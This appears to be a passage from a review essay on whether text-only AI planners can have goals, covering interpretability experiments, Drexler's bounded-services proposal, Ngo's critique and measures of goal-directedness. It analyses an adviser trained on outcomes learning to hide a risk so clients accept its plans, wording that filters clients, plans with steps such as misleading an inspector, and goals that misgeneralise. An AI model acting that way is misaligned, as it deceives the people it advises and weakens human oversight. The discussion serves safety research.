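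This would also test Hanna and Ameisen's idea that training favors planning more strongly when a network's reward depends on its own earlier output. The answer matters for text-only systems because developers now train many language models with rewards based on text the models wrote. A planning service that outputs only text could therefore still have learned from the success of its plans.

### A rhyme and a lasting goal

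Claude's goal in the carrot couplet concerns only the text, and writing the word "rabbit" achieves it. Getting a box onto a target is a goal about the world, so a network that pursues it needs some way to relate its actions to the state of the puzzle.

Claude also has to maintain a representation of "rabbit" for only one line. GPT-OSS-20B can reach a goal many moves away, but the program puts the goal back into the prompt at every step, so the network doesn't have to store it between moves. The mouse's preference for the top-right corner is more lasting in one sense, because it is built into the weights and affects the mouse's behavior across mazes. To test whether an agent with a memory maintains a goal by itself, researchers could hide the goal after a few moves and check whether the agent still represents it and uses it to choose moves.

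An agent with a lasting goal should also look for another way when something blocks its path. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", Claude ended the line with "habit", which looks like a second route to the same rhyme. But when they added "green" to another poem, Claude wrote a line that led to "green" and gave up the rhyme. GPT-OSS-20B behaved more persistently, fetching a key whenever a locked door blocked its way, although the prompt had explained how keys and doors worked. Arghal and colleagues trained their probes on grids without keys or doors, so we don't know whether the model kept representing the goal during the detour.

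### Drexler's case for bounded planners

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that developers can obtain very general abilities from a collection of AI services without building a single agent that pursues its own goals. His example of planning is engineering design. A design service discusses with a client what to build, turns the client's wishes into technical requirements, then generates, simulates and scores candidate designs. The client sees the proposals and decides what to do.

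Drexler accepts that such a service needs abilities that people associate with dangerous agents, including modelling the outside world, making plans and communicating with people. But he claims that no part of the service has the task of improving itself or bringing about some preferred state of the world. He also expects developers to select against activity unrelated to the task, because it wastes resources.

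A service that simulates and scores designs already forms and evaluates plans, which satisfies two of Bush and colleagues' three requirements. Finding planning inside a network that produces only text therefore doesn't refute Drexler. A goal that outlasted the task and influenced the network's answers to unrelated requests would be evidence against his view, but none of the experiments in the table tested for one.

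Drexler also considers whether an adviser would manipulate its clients. Suppose a plan is worth 6 points if the client carries it out and nothing otherwise. Clients accept it 50% of the time when the adviser describes it honestly and 90% of the time when the adviser hides a risk. If developers optimise the adviser for results, the honest description scores an average of 0.5 × 6 = 3 points and the deceptive one 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. Drexler proposes optimising advice for the results expected if the client accepts it. Both descriptions then score 6, so the adviser gains nothing by hiding the risk.

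The proposal assumes that a change in wording doesn't change which clients accept. Suppose a plan works for 90% of experienced clients and 50% of novices, and equal numbers of each ask for it. If everyone accepts, it succeeds 70% of the time. If the adviser words it so that the novices refuse, it succeeds for 90% of those who accept, although the plan is no better. Developers would need to score each plan as if every client had carried it out, but they can't observe what would have happened to the clients who refused.

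Drexler himself warns that competition may favour advice that appeals to clients over advice that helps them. He is more confident that such services can be safe than that companies will build them that way.

### The critics' reply

Richard Ngo, who discussed the proposal with Drexler, agrees that AI services will probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs before a single system can do nearly everything. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he also accepts that developers can train many services to stay within a bounded task. His main objection is that services become harder to make safe as they become more powerful, but weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

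Ngo thinks developers may reach general abilities by training agents through fairly unconstrained interaction with simulated worlds, and that using such an agent as a planning service would not make its internal goals narrow. His claim is about the training target, and the experiments don't settle it. The maze mouse experiment shows that a preference learned in training can persist where it no longer earns a reward, but that preference was only for a corner of a maze. Drexler argues that human-like abilities don't imply human-like goals, and that even open-ended training can produce skills for bounded tasks, though he acknowledges that such training has its own risks.

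Ngo is also concerned about the service that coordinates all the others. It would need broad knowledge and might have to monitor plans over long periods, so it is harder to see how its task could stay bounded. He expects Drexler to answer that developers could divide this service into smaller ones too. If so, the two disagree about whether the divided system could compete. Experiments on couplets and small grids can't settle this because they don't involve long projects.

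The two also disagree about how long people will stay in charge. Drexler says that a system able to make excellent decisions can instead suggest excellent options. He argues that people can choose among these without losing much time, because strategic decisions are seldom as urgent as guiding a missile or trading shares. Ngo replies that a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's advice, and that the company might then connect its AI services into one system with a goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous.

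Even a planner that stops after each answer can write a plan with a harmful step, such as misleading an inspector. The plan then contains a harmful aim, whether or not the network has a lasting goal, and becomes dangerous if someone carries it out without noticing that aim.

### Goals in mechanisms and goals in behaviour

Whether a system that only outputs text can have a goal also depends on the definition of a goal. On a mechanistic account, a goal is a representation inside the network, so it is present during a forward pass even if nobody uses the output.

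On a behavioural account, a system has a goal to the extent that assuming the goal helps us predict what it does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this into a score. For a single choice among n actions, they compare the system with model agents that choose action a with a probability proportional to

e^(β × U(a))

U(a) is the expected value of the action for the supposed goal. At β = 0 the model agent chooses at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably it chooses the best action. The score is the average of

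ln p(a) − ln(1/n)

over the actions the system actually takes, where p(a) is the probability that the best-fitting model agent gives to the action.

In the paper's example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese, and goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The value is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best-fitting model agent also chooses the cheese 80% of the time, so the average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69.

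MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. A system that only gives advice can still score above zero, because it can affect a goal through the person it advises. Suppose an adviser tells a client where the cheese is and is right 80% of the time. The client follows the advice half the time and otherwise moves at random. Correct advice now has an expected value of +0.5 and wrong advice −0.5. Doubling β offsets this, so the score is still 0.19. The score would be the same if the client followed the advice one time in ten, and would fall to zero only if the advice had no influence.

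On this measure, the important difference is between some influence and none. An adviser whose advice people sometimes follow can be just as goal-directed as a robot that acts on its own output. But researchers have to measure the adviser's effect on something outside its text. MacDermott and colleagues consider it uninformative to measure a language model against its own text, because any system that always gives the same answer to the same input can be described as perfectly pursuing the goal of producing exactly those answers.

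The score also depends on the situations in which researchers observe the system. An agent can seem to pursue the right goal during training while actually following something else, as the maze mouse did. MacDermott and colleagues think that examining a network's mechanisms might one day reveal its goals more reliably. Arghal and colleagues add that an agent may have a goal but lack the ability to reach it, and that behaviour alone can't always distinguish this from not having the goal.

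In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue that neither approach can measure goals objectively. They imagine a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow. Nothing inside the mouse represents cheese, so whether we call cheese its goal depends partly on its surroundings. They also doubt that we can specify a goal precisely enough, since the mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. They cite research on real mice whose brain activity tracked their progress through a task rather than a particular goal.

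Experiments can reduce some of these ambiguities. When Langosco and colleagues offered their agent a yellow gem and a red line, its choice showed that colour mattered more than shape. Such tests can exclude only the alternative descriptions that predict different behaviour. For a plan-writing system, the most useful descriptions to exclude are those that predict harm in new situations.

### What changes when people carry out the plan

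Even if a planner and an agent contain the same mechanisms, the difference in output matters because people can inspect the planner's whole plan before anything happens and reject it or change a step. However, the plan may not reveal why the model chose it. Ma and Rui study planning that takes place entirely in a model's activations, where a reader of the text can't see it.

Review takes time, and how much it delays the work depends on the task. Drexler distinguishes participating in a process from setting its objectives and monitoring it. Participation may cause delays, although it can also be useful. Setting objectives and monitoring happen outside the research loop, so they need not slow basic AI research. He notes that applications that directly affect the world raise different concerns.

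A planner that writes one complete plan gets no information about what happens when people carry it out. If they report each result and ask for a revised plan, the planner receives much the same information as an agent. The more often they do this and the less they question the revised plans, the more the planner and the people together behave like an agent.

The outcome also depends on which model carries out the plan. In *Plan-and-Patch* (2026), two language models, Qwen3-8B and Claude Sonnet 5, received identical stored plans for the same simulated tasks. When a plan failed, a planner rewrote part of it. Whether the repair worked depended on both the executor and the format of the plan. An executor can also refuse a step that the planner should not have proposed, if it recognises the problem.
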